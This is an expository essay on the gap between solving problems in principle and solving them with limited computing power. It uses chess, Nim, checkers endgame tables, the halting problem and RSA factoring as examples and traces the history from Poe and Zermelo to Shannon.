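# Solving a problem in principle and solving it with limited computing power

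## What it means to solve a problem in principle

Solving a problem in principle means specifying a method that would give the right answer on a computer with unlimited time and memory. Solving it in practice means having a method that gives a good enough answer, soon enough to be useful, on a machine someone can build. Chess is the usual example of how decades can separate the two. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described a method that would play perfectly and explained why no machine could carry it out. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which did not play perfectly, became the first computer to beat the reigning world champion in a match when it defeated Garry Kasparov.

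### Algorithms and what they cost

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that turns an input into an output. Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* also requires that the procedure stop after finitely many steps, that each step have one precise meaning, and that a person with pencil and paper be able, in principle, to carry out every step exactly. Knuth's example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both without remainder. The algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller. If the remainder is zero, the smaller number is the answer. Otherwise, it repeats the process with the smaller number and the remainder. For 544 and 119, the successive remainders are 68, 51, 17 and 0, so the answer is 17.

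An algorithm is correct if it stops with the right answer on every permitted input. The proof for Euclid's algorithm is short. Any number that divides both members of a pair also divides the remainder, and any number that divides the smaller member and the remainder also divides the larger, so each round preserves the greatest common divisor. The remainder gets smaller each round and cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm stops.

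Two correct algorithms for the same problem can require very different amounts of computation. A cruder alternative to Euclid's algorithm starts at the smaller number and counts down, testing every whole number until one divides both. This method of trying every possibility, called brute force, is just as correct as Euclid's. But if the smaller number is a million, brute force can take close to a million tests, while Euclid's algorithm needs about a dozen divisions on average.

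Time here means the number of basic steps a method takes. Memory is the amount it has to store while it runs. Methods that learn from examples also need data, meaning the examples required before their answers become reliable. A method can often use less of one resource by using more of another. For example, a program that looks up its answers in a stored table takes less time but more memory.

An *unbounded solution* is a fully specified method that gives the right answer if computing time and memory are unlimited. A *bounded solution* is a method that gives a good enough answer in the time available, on a computer that people can build. The second definition requires only a good enough answer because, as Shannon remarked, the answers to problems like chess have a continuous range of quality. He added that an engineer might be content with a machine that designed good electrical filters,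 even if they were not always the best possible. Sometimes one method meets both definitions, as Euclid's does for numbers of ordinary size.

### A perfect method on a small board

Tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) is small enough to show the perfect method for chess at work. Take this position, with X to move:

```
X  X  .
O  O  .
X  .  O
```

X can play in three squares. After some of those moves O has a choice of replies, and then X fills the last square. A *game tree* is a drawing of all these continuations as branches from the current position. A *ply* is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. A game's *branching factor* is the typical number of legal moves in a position. In tic-tac-toe the first player has nine possible moves, and the number drops by one with each ply. In chess it stays at about 30 for most of the game.

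The method for choosing a move, *minimax*, starts at the ends of the tree, where the rules alone determine the result. It scores a win for X as +1, a draw as 0 and a win for O as −1, then works backwards, assuming that X always picks the highest available score and O the lowest.

- If X takes the top right square, X completes the top row. The score is +1.
- If X takes the middle right square, O can reply at the top right, which leads to a draw, or at the bottom, which lets X complete the top row. O prefers the draw, so this move is worth 0.
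- If X takes the bottom square, O can reply at the middle right and complete the middle row. The other reply leads only to a draw, so O takes the win and the move is worth −1.

X compares +1, 0 and −1 and plays at the top right. The procedure needs the rules of the game and a complete list of continuations, but no knowledge of how to play well. It gives a best move for whichever side is to play.

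Starting from an empty tic-tac-toe board, the same procedure goes through 255,168 possible games, which takes an ordinary computer well under a second. The game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Since there are only 5,478 legal positions, a programmer could also run the calculation once, store the best move for each position, and have the program look up its moves.

### Five states of knowledge

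People call a problem "unsolved" in several different situations, and how much a faster computer could help depends on the situation. Five of these situations matter here, and there are examples of each in games.

The worst situation is to be unable to say precisely what the goal is. Imagine a programmer, before anyone had thought of game trees, who decides that a chess program should always choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness. The programmer writes G(m) for the ideal goodness of the move m, and the instruction becomes "choose the m for which G(m) is largest", which looks like mathematics. Much of the program is easy to write: a part that displays the board, a part that reads the opponent's move, a part that lists the legal replies, with random numbers standing in for G. Then the programmer comes to the routine that computes G and has nothing to put in it. The letter was a name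 for whatever it is that makes a move good, and the programmer did not know what that was. Unlimited computing power would not help, because there is no calculation to run. (Nor was the rest of the code necessary to find this out. An attempt to write the one missing routine on paper would have shown it sooner.)

Minimax defines the goodness of a move as +1 if the player can force a win after it, 0 if the player can force a draw but no more, and −1 if the opponent can force a win. This definition is exact and also provides a way to compute the value, which not every exact definition does. Knuth gives the example of an instruction to jump to another step if 4 is the largest integer n for which wⁿ + xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The condition has a definite meaning, but nobody can carry out the instruction until someone finds an algorithm to determine whether the condition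 is true.

A proof can also establish that an answer exists without identifying it. Chess has no element of chance after the choice of colours, and both players see everything. Shannon notes that every position must therefore belong to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The theorem does not establish which class a given position belongs to.

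Shannon's second example proves more with even less calculation. If the rules of chess were changed only to let players pass instead of moving, White could force at least a draw from the opening position. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. Otherwise White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position White just faced. White had no winning move there, so Black has none now. Black therefore cannot force a win, and by the threefold classification White can force at least a draw.

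Following every step of this proof does not make anyone better at the game. The proof does not show which of its two cases is true, so White still does not know whether to pass. If a winning move exists, passing gives Black the same opportunity. A search of the game tree could in principle settle the question, but the proof does not use one. The argument also fails for real chess, where passing is illegal and players sometimes lose because they have to move.

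Real chess is a third case. The goal is exact, and minimax carried to the end of every possible game is a correct method. The search must eventually stop, because a rule makes the game a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But the number of lines of play from the opening position has more than a hundred digits. Knuth uses this case to argue that a useful algorithm needs "not only a finite number of steps, but a very finite number". He thought it a safe bet that nobody then alive would ever learn whether White can always win. Full minimax is therefore an unbounded solution to chess but not a bounded one.

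Searching the full game tree solves tic-tac-toe even with limited computing power, because the tree is small. Nobody had to discover anything more about the game to make the method practical. The same would be true of chess if computers were fast enough to search its full tree.

The remaining possibility is that a quick, exact rule makes the search unnecessary. The standard example is Nim, in which two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of three piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton's *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901) gives a rule for perfect play that doesn't require searching the game tree.

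The rule uses binary notation, which writes a number as a sum of ones, twos, fours, eights and so on, with a 1 for each that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. Write the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, Bouton calls the position safe, meaning safe to leave for the opponent. His worked example starts from piles of 9, 5 and 12, which are safe. The opponent takes two counters from the pile of nine:

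| Pile | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The eights, fours and twos columns are now odd. To make them even again, the player must flip the digits in those columns for one pile. The change has to make the pile smaller, so the player must choose the pile of twelve, the only one with a 1 in the eights column. Flipping its three digits turns 1100 into 0010, which is two, so the winning move is to take ten counters from that pile.

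This works because a player who faces a safe position has to change exactly one pile. That alters at least one digit in one row, so at least one column becomes odd and the new position is unsafe. From an unsafe position, a player can always reach a safe one, as in the example, by choosing a pile with a 1 in the leftmost odd column, changing that 1 to 0, and adjusting the digits to its right so that every column is even. A 1 is worth more than all the digits to its right combined, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal. The empty table is a safe position, so the player who always leaves safe positions takes the last counter.

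A game with a huge tree can still be easy to solve. In Nim, three piles of a million counters produce a tree far too large to search, but Bouton's rule solves the position using twenty columns of binary digits. The size of the tree determines how much computation brute force needs, but a faster method may exist. For chess, Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find a simple exact rule, because the rules of the game are so arbitrary and complicated.

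### Problems that no algorithm solves

Mathematicians have proved that some problems, called *uncomputable*, cannot be solved by any algorithm, however long it runs. The classic example, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, is the halting problem of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Suppose an algorithm could always decide correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then use it to build a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs for ever; if the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the algorithm's answer says it will do. The algorithm is wrong in this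 case, so no algorithm can always decide correctly.

The halting problem therefore has no solution, even with unlimited computing power. Chess does have one because it is a finite game, but the calculation is too long to carry out in practice.

### From the unbounded to the bounded

In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, made a similar distinction between open problems in its own field. It said that researchers already knew how to solve some of them in principle but not in practice, while others could not be solved even by brute force. Its example of the second kind was writing a program that, run on a computer the size of Jupiter, would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The goal is easy to state, but according to MIRI no one knew how to write the program.

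The examples above show two easy ways to get from an unbounded solution, where one exists, to a bounded one. Tic-tac-toe is so small that the perfect method is already practical, and a theorem about Nim makes the search unnecessary. Neither way works for chess, because its tree is too large for any computer to search completely and nobody has found an exact rule. Yet machines now play chess better than any human, which raises the question of what people must add to an unbounded solution to obtain a bounded one.

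## Poe, Shannon and the first method for perfect chess

In April 1836, before anyone had described a game tree, Edgar Allan Poe argued in "Maelzel's Chess-Player" that no machine could play chess at all (text in Burton Pollin's *April 1836 (Texts)*, 1997). Shannon's method for perfect play shows that Poe was wrong, but the accompanying arithmetic shows that the method takes too much computation to use in a game.

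### The Turk and Poe's argument

Poe was writing about a touring exhibit now usually called the Mechanical Turk. It was a large figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a wooden box with a chessboard on top. Baron Wolfgang von Kempelen had built it in 1769, and by the 1830s Johann Maelzel was showing it in American cities. Before each game, Maelzel opened the doors of the box in a fixed order and held a candle behind the machinery, so the audience thought they had seen the whole interior. The figure then played a volunteer and usually won.

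Poe watched the show in Richmond, Virginia, and concluded that a man was hidden inside. He had some good evidence. The box was three and a half feet long, enough for a grown man. The figure took longer over some moves than others, which a clockwork device had no reason to do. An assistant named Schlumberger was never visible during a game, and when he fell ill the games stopped. Poe was right about the hidden man. But he also thought he could prove the point "a priori", without looking at the box, by comparing the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, which was meant to compute and print astronomical and navigational tables. His argument has five steps:

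1. In arithmetic and algebra, the data fix the result. Each step follows from the one before and could not be otherwise.
2. A machine can therefore calculate. Its builder can arrange the parts so that, once someone sets it to the data, it runs through the necessary steps to the answer.
3. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the move before. Different spectators would advise different moves, and the uncertainty grows as the game goes on.
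4. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, the "indeterminate will" of its opponent would upset them.
5. Playing chess is therefore nothing like calculating, and a mind must be directing the Turk.

Robert Willis had already written in an 1821 pamphlet, now on Project Gutenberg, that a mechanism "cannot be made to vary its operations" to meet the changing circumstances of a game.

### Where the argument fails

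Poe was right about calculation, and right that the rules of chess leave the player a choice. But a machine's builder can add a procedure for making that choice. Shannon gives about the simplest one possible, which is to number the legal moves in some standard order and always play the first. A machine that does this plays terribly, but the position determines each of its moves as strictly as a division determines its remainder.

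The opponent's free will is no obstacle either. Babbage's machine applied the same instructions to any numbers its user entered, so it did not need to know them in advance. A chess opponent also supplies new data at each turn, but has only about 30 legal moves to choose from. A procedure with a reply to each of those moves covers every choice the opponent could make. Tic-tac-toe programs already have a reply to every square the opponent might pick.

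Poe was right that uncertainty grows as a chess game proceeds. Each further move multiplies the number of continuations that a procedure may have to consider, which increases the computation a machine needs but doesn't make machine play impossible. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI safety, credits Poe with noticing what makes chess computationally hard, but calls his conclusion "still entirely wrong".

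According to Communications of the ACM, Babbage is said to have lost a game to the Turk in 1819. He did not share Poe's view of what his own calculating machines could do. In July 1864 The Spectator reported his opinion that automata built on the same general theory could in principle play every game of skill. He had also done some work on designing one for tic-tac-toe.

### Would a chess machine always win?

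Shannon mentioned Poe's essay in 1950, but he said nothing about determinate and indeterminate steps. He objected to a different part, in which Poe pointed out that the Turk sometimes lost. A pure machine, according to Poe, would always win. Once someone had found the principle by which a machine could play, an extension of the principle would let it win one game, and a further extension would let it win them all. It was highly improbable that the inventor would have stopped halfway, so the Turk was not a machine. (This reasoning starts by supposing that someone has found the very principle that the a priori argument rules out, so it has to stand as a separate argument.)

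Shannon replied that Poe's conclusion was a "non sequitur" and that Poe had assumed a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally. No machine could win every game anyway, because if two inventors built machines on the same principle and set them against each other, at most one could win.

Poe claimed only that the difficulty was no greater "as regards the principle of the operations necessary". He was partly right. A program that searches part of the game tree can work on the same principle as one that searches all of it, and the program for the full search may even be simpler to write. But the full search could take longer than anyone can wait. An inventor might therefore know exactly how to perfect the machine and still be unable to do it, a possibility Poe dismissed.

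### From a rook endgame to a theory of computation

The first machine that really played chess handled only one ending. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built it in 1912 and showed it in Paris in 1914. It played a king and rook against a human's lone king and forced checkmate however the human played. *The Chess Player*, a Google Arts & Culture exhibit by the Torres Quevedo Museum, explains that he wanted a machine that could observe its opponent's freely chosen moves and respond to them.

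Shannon thought the idea was advanced for its time but the problem was fairly simple, because a person can write down explicit rules for playing this ending. The ending also has few positions, since three pieces can stand on a chessboard in fewer than 250,000 ways, including illegal ones. Torres's machine was therefore no evidence that anyone could mechanise the whole game. But it did refute Poe's claim that an opponent's will must disrupt a mechanism, since it won against opponents who moved as they liked.

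In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what historians generally regard as the first formal theorem of game theory. Accounts of what he proved vary considerably. In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper and found that most modern versions of "Zermelo's theorem" only partly match it.

Zermelo asked whether the value of a chess position has an objective mathematical meaning, one that does not depend on vague notions such as a "perfect player". He was not offering a method of practical play. To define a winning position, he considered all the possible continuations from it. White can force a win within r plies exactly when there is a non-empty collection of these continuations with two properties:

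- Every continuation in the collection ends in a win for White within r plies.
- Wherever Black could have moved differently, the collection also contains a continuation that is the same up to that point and then has Black's other move.

White follows one of these lines and, whenever Black departs from it, switches to another that begins with the moves already played. The second property is therefore exactly what a plan needs to work whatever moves the opponent chooses.

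Zermelo defined a similar collection for lines in which White never loses. If White has no winning collection but does have one of these, White can force at least a draw. If White has neither, Black can force a win. This is the basis of the threefold classification that Shannon used. Schwalbe and Walker think that the classification comes close to what Zermelo did but covers only a minor part of his paper. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*, from the history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, goes further and says that Zermelo did not prove that chess is determinate. The disagreement seems to be mostly about emphasis, since the classification follows from his definitions but was not his main result. The Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár stated the classification in full in 1928–29.

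Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win could take. He claimed that it never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. He argued that if a winning line passed through the same position twice, White could have played the first time as he did the second time, and won sooner. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König found a gap in this proof. Black might not make the same replies when White changes his play, and Zermelo had not shown that White would still win sooner in that case. Zermelo supplied a new proof in an appendix to König's paper, and Kalmár later showed that a proof based on avoiding repetition could also work.

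We can see why the claim is true by labelling each winning position with the fewest plies in which White can force the win. White can always make a move that lowers the label, and every reply by Black lowers it again. Each position has only one label, so no position comes up twice when White plays this way.

Schwalbe and Walker found that Zermelo's paper does not use minimax's method of working backwards from the end of the game, though textbooks often credit him with it. The earliest proof they know of that uses this method is in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Zermelo's version of chess had no rule to prevent endless games, so some lines of play had no last move to work back from.

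In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently gave exact definitions of what a mechanical procedure can compute. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol it has just read, a finite table of instructions specifies what to write, which way to move and what state to enter next. One fixed table can therefore produce different behaviour for different inputs, which Willis had said a mechanism could not do. The symbols can stand for numbers or for chess pieces on squares. Turing also showed that a single machine could do the work of any other if someone wrote the other machine's table on its tape. From then on, people could approach the question of whether a machine could play chess by asking whether the instructions could be written.

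It is hard to tell how much Shannon owed to this theory. His chess paper cites neither Church nor Turing, and Babbage and Torres had both seen long before 1936 that machines could play games. But Shannon could assume a general-purpose computer, which neither of them had. One of its basic instructions compared two stored numbers and made the computer go to a different next instruction depending on which was larger.

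### Shannon's perfect method

Shannon starts by defining a position. It includes where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and whether the kings and rooks have moved, which affects castling. It also includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the last move itself, because one type of pawn capture, *en passant*, is legal only immediately after the move that allows it. With this information, the machine does not need the rest of the game's history. For simplicity, Shannon ignores the rule that allows a draw when a position occurs three times.

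From any position, the machine then lists every line of play to the end of the game, works back from the results by minimax, and plays a move with the best value, as in the tic-tac-toe example. None of these steps requires judgement. Shannon showed how a machine could list the moves, with the board stored as 64 numbers, one for each square. To find a bishop's moves, the machine checks the next square along a diagonal. If the square is empty, the machine records a move there and checks the one after it. If the square holds an enemy piece, it records a capture and goes on to the next diagonal. If it reaches one of its own pieces or the edge of the board, it goes on to the next diagonal without recording anything. Similar routines handle the other pieces, and the machine then discards any move that would leave its own king in check.

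The search can finish only if every line of play ends. Without a rule to stop them, both players could move their knights out and back forever, and the machine would never reach a result on that line to work back from. The fifty-move rule prevents this by ending such games in a draw.

Captures and pawn moves restart the count of fifty moves by each side, but they must run out, because captured pieces do not return and pawns cannot move backwards. The 16 pawns can make at most six moves each, or 96 in total, and 30 pieces and pawns can be captured, excluding the kings. The count can therefore restart at most 126 times. With at most 50 moves leading up to each restart and 50 after the last, a game can last no more than 127 × 50 = 6,350 moves. Shannon gives this figure in a footnote, without showing how he got it. The real maximum is somewhat lower, because some moves are both pawn moves and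 captures, but any limit is enough to make the tree finite.

### How many games

To estimate the size of the tree, Shannon used figures from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had averaged the number of legal moves over many master games. With an average near 30, one move by White and a reply by Black can happen in about 30 × 30 = 900 ways, which Shannon rounded to 10³. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, so the number of variations is

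(10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰.

Shannon considered this conservative because masters usually resign a lost game, while the machine would have to continue to checkmate. Rounding 900 up to 1,000 overstates the total, but not by enough to matter, since using 900 gives about 10¹¹⁸.

He then imagined a machine that calculates a million variations a second. It would need 10¹¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years, to choose its first move. Shannon gives the time as "over 10⁹⁰ years". This lower bound is correct but too small by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶, and he does not explain how he got it. Both figures far exceed the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years, so the conclusion is the same.

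### How many positions

Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that lists every possible position with the right move next to it. The machine would only have to look up the current position. He estimated the number of entries as

64! / (32! (8!)² (2!)⁶), or roughly 10⁴³.

The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to the one given, so 8! is 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Dividing 64! by 32! gives the number of ways to place 32 different pieces on 64 squares. The formula also divides by 8! twice because each side's eight pawns are interchangeable, and by 2! six times because each side has two identical rooks, knights and bishops. The result is about 4.6 × 10⁴².

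This is only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out every position in which a piece is missing or a pawn has been promoted, and it includes impossible ones, such as those with pawns on the first rank. In *John's Chess Playground*, John Tromp gives a better estimate of about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. He and Peter Österlund, who wrote the chess program Texel, drew a million random candidate positions and, for each one, looked for either a sequence of legal moves leading to it or a proof that none exists. Tromp reports in *On the number of chess positions* that 56,011 were legal. Multiplying that share by the total number of candidates gives the estimate. A second million gave nearly the same answer, and a later post under the same title combines the two samples to get (4.822 ± 0.028) × 10⁴⁴.

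Most of these positions would look strange to a chess player because they contain unlikely numbers of promoted pieces. Daniel Gourion, a mathematician at Avignon, proved that fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal positions are possible without promotion. A perfect player still needs an answer for any position an opponent can bring about.

| What the machine must go through | Number | Years at one per microsecond |
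|---|---|---|
| Variations (Shannon) | 10¹²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ |
| Positions (Shannon) | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Legal positions (Tromp) | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.5 × 10³¹ |

There are far fewer positions than games because many different games pass through the same position. Suppose each side has five quiet piece moves to make, and the moves do not interfere with one another. White can make them in 120 different orders and so can Black, so 120 × 120 = 14,400 sequences all lead to one position. The tree search works out that position's value again every time it appears, while the dictionary stores it once. The number of games also keeps multiplying as games get longer, but the number of ways to arrange the pieces on 64 squares stays the same. (Tic-tac-toe has far fewer positions than games for the same reason.)

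Working through positions instead of games cuts the work by a factor of about 10⁷⁵, but at Shannon's speed it would still take about 10²¹ times the age of the universe. The dictionary would also weigh about 20,000 trillion tonnes, even if each entry took up a single atom of silicon. A strict version would be larger still, because Shannon's definition of a position includes the count towards the fifty-move rule, so the same arrangement of pieces may need different entries at different counts.

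### Between legal chess and perfect chess

Shannon imagined a chess game between Mr. A and Mr. B, two players with unlimited powers of calculation. They draw for colours, look at the board for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw. For such players, the result of perfect play is already contained in the starting position, much as Poe said the answer is contained in the data in algebra, which he contrasted with chess. A fixed procedure would find that result, just as Euclid's algorithm finds 17 from 544 and 119.

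Nobody has completed the procedure, so nobody knows for certain what the result is. Shannon thought master games suggested it was a draw. For example, 25 of the 34 games in the world championship match between José Raúl Capablanca and Alexander Alekhine were draws.

His method therefore settled whether chess is mechanical, but it didn't help anyone build a machine that could play an actual game. A program that only follows the rules is easy to write but plays very badly. When Shannon played against random legal moves, he usually gave checkmate within four or five moves. He wanted a machine that played somewhere between this level and perfection, perhaps as well as a strong human player.

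With three minutes for each move, such a machine could examine 180 million of the 10¹²⁰ variations at one per microsecond. The perfect method doesn't specify which 180 million to choose, or how to judge a position when the search has to stop before the game is over.

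## Why a correct method may never finish

If every position has 30 legal moves, a game tree has 30ᵈ positions after d plies. The table gives the time a computer needs to examine every position at a given depth.

| Plies ahead | Positions | At a million a second | At a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds | 0.0008 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
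| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days | 11 minutes |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years | 6.8 days |

A chess computer that is a thousand times faster than another can search only two plies further in about the same time, because two more plies multiply the number of positions by 900. If computers kept doubling in speed every two years, brute force would gain two plies about every 20 years. Extending the search from six plies to the 80 of Shannon's typical chess game would take more than 700 years.

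Chess players measure playing strength by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that, in chess programs from 1957 to 2019, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points. Programmers were also improving their methods during those years, so this correlation doesn't show how much of the gain came from computing power alone.

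The running time of many methods grows much more slowly than this. Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle matrices with ten times as many rows in the same time. Computer scientists call a running time *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and *exponential* if the size appears in the exponent, as the depth does in 30ᵈ.

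How to make a solution that assumes unlimited computing power work with limited power depends on the problem. People may only have to wait for faster machines, or they may need to find a better exact method or accept a good answer instead of a perfect one. Some families of problems provably have no exact method that is fast in every case.

### Checkers and chess endings

Checkers, or draughts on an 8-by-8 board, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They had begun the project in 1989.

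The team worked from both ends of the game. At the end of the game, a position with one piece on the board is a win for the side that owns it. Every line of play from a two-piece position either leads to a one-piece position or repeats, so the computer could work out the two-piece positions next, then those with three pieces, and so on. By 2005 the team had the exact value of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, compressed into 237 gigabytes.

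Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until the lines needed for the proof reached these tables. To show that a player can avoid losing, the proof needed only one adequate move for that player at each turn, whatever the opponent played. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million.

Faster machines made a large difference. The tables for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996. The team then stopped, which IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* attributes to a lack of processing power and memory. When the work restarted in 2001, computing the same tables took a month. Better algorithms also helped, including one invented specifically for solving games, which always works next on the part of the proof that looks easiest to complete. But solving checkers did not require discovering a rule for perfect play, like the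 one Bouton found for Nim.

Schaeffer and colleagues call checkers *weakly solved* because they have a strategy that never loses from the starting position. If the opponent blunders, the proof may not show how to win. A *strongly solved* game has a known result for every position that can arise. Endgame tables, built backwards from checkmate, provide this kind of solution for chess endings with few pieces.

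The piece counts for these tables include the two kings. In revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the chess site Lichess credited Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free seven-piece set. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight, about 90 times as many, according to Lichess' *Op1*. The eight-piece tables also depend on one another. A capture leads to a seven-piece ending, but a promotion leads to a different eight-piece ending, whose table must already exist. A king, rook and three pawns against a king, rook and pawn can turn into 175 other eight-piece endings.

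In 2025 Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas worked on putting a partial eight-piece set online. It covers most positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture first, which removes most of the dependence on other tables. The set contains only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in practice, and it takes up about 69 terabytes. Lichess described the complete eight-piece set as "not on the horizon".

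A full set of 8-piece chess endgame tables looked somewhat closer by the end of May 2026. De Man, writing as syzygy, had released a program in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* that can build the tables on an ordinary but well-equipped computer. At first he expected a single table without pawns to take weeks or months, and doubted that anyone would finish the set soon, if ever. After building two of the 2,520 tables, one of them in under six hours, he estimated about two weeks for the largest tables without pawns and a month for the largest with one pawn. The main obstacle was then storage, since the full set would need 1.5 to 2 petabytes.

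Faster machines with bigger disks may therefore complete the eight-piece tables, but they won't get to 32 pieces this way. The whole game has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions by Tromp's estimate, far too many to store. A proof like the one for checkers would not have to store or visit them all. Nobody knows what share it would need, but even one in five million would be about 10³⁸ positions.

### Factoring a 250-digit number

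Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply together to give it. The brute-force method, trial division, divides the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on until one of them leaves no remainder. It can stop at the square root, because a number that is not prime has a factor no larger than that. For a 250-digit number, this can still take about 10¹²⁵ divisions.

RSA-250 is a 250-digit number from a set of challenges published by RSA Security, a company whose encryption scheme relies on factoring being hard. Its smaller prime factor is about 3.3 × 10¹²⁴. Trial division would take about 10⁹³ years to reach it, even at a trillion trillion divisions a second. In February 2020, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues announced both factors in *Factorization of RSA-250*. Their computation took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. That is about 2 × 10²⁰ clock ticks,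 so even at one division per tick, trial division would have taken more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as long.

One way to factor a number N is to look for two squares, x² and y², that leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). Unless N divides x − y or x + y, each of them shares a factor with N, which Euclid's algorithm finds quickly.

For example, take N = 1649.

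- 41² = 1681, which leaves a remainder of 32.
- 43² = 1849, which leaves a remainder of 200.
- Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80².
- 41 × 43 = 1763, which leaves a remainder of 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
- 114 − 80 = 34, and the greatest common divisor of 34 and 1649 is 17. The factors are 17 and 97.

To find remainders that multiply to a square, the method factors each remainder into small primes. It then chooses a set of remainders whose product contains every prime an even number of times, which makes the product a square. Here 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5², so their product, 2⁸ × 5², is a square. Once there are more remainders than primes in use, some set must work, and standard linear algebra finds it.

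Collecting suitable remainders, called sieving, takes most of the computing time, because few remainders break up entirely into small primes when N is large. The *number field sieve*, which Boudot and colleagues used, follows a similar procedure in larger systems of numbers. This lets it work with much smaller quantities, which are more likely to break up. Sieving for RSA-250 took 2,450 core-years and the linear algebra took the other 250. Boudot, Gaudry and Guillevic (2020) report that variants of the algorithm and careful choices of settings also reduced the computing time for their slightly smaller records well below what earlier records had suggested.

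Adding ten digits to a number multiplies the work of trial division by 100,000. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, estimated that the 260-digit RSA-260 would take only about three times as much work as RSA-250 with the number field sieve. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), he also used the number field sieve but moved the heaviest parts to graphics processors (GPUs). The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, which he valued at roughly $414,000. Lu estimated that better engineering had cut the practical cost of sieving about tenfold.

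The better method makes larger numbers practical to factor, but those recommended for RSA keys are still too large. The recommended minimum is now 2,048 bits, or 617 digits. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a key of that size would take about 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-260. Nobody has proved that a much faster method for ordinary computers is impossible.

### Settling for a good answer

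A number close to a factor is useless in factoring, but a move in a game can be good without being perfect. Chinook, a checkers program from Schaeffer's team, searched a limited number of moves ahead and then estimated which side was better. It narrowly lost a match to the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992. By 1996 it was much stronger than any human player, eleven years before the team proved that perfect play leads to a draw.

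Chinook's estimates were *heuristics*, rules that usually help but are not guaranteed to. The team also used them to choose which positions to examine next in the search for the proof, but did not accept them as evidence of the final result.

The strongest chess programs beat every human, but perfect play is still out of reach except in positions simple enough for the endgame tables. In other positions, nobody knows how far the programs' play is from perfect. In 1976, Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a game from an eight-piece ending that the new tables show was a win for White. According to Lichess, the win is tricky to find even with a chess program's help.

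Some other problems have a quick method with a guaranteed limit on how bad its answer can be. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities, travelling in straight lines. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours. Some exact methods are faster than trying them all, but every known one takes exponential time in the worst case. The salesman can instead start by building the shortest network of lines that connects all the cities, repeatedly adding the shortest line between two parts that are not yet connected. He then walks around the network, using each line twice, and takes a short cut whenever the route would lead him back to a city he has already visited.

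The salesman can be sure that his tour is at most twice as long as the best one, even though he doesn't know the best one. Removing one leg from the best tour leaves a network that connects all the cities, so the shortest such network cannot be longer than the best tour. Walking each line of the shortest network twice therefore gives a route at most twice as long as the best tour, and the short cuts never add to it.

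### Chess on a board of any size

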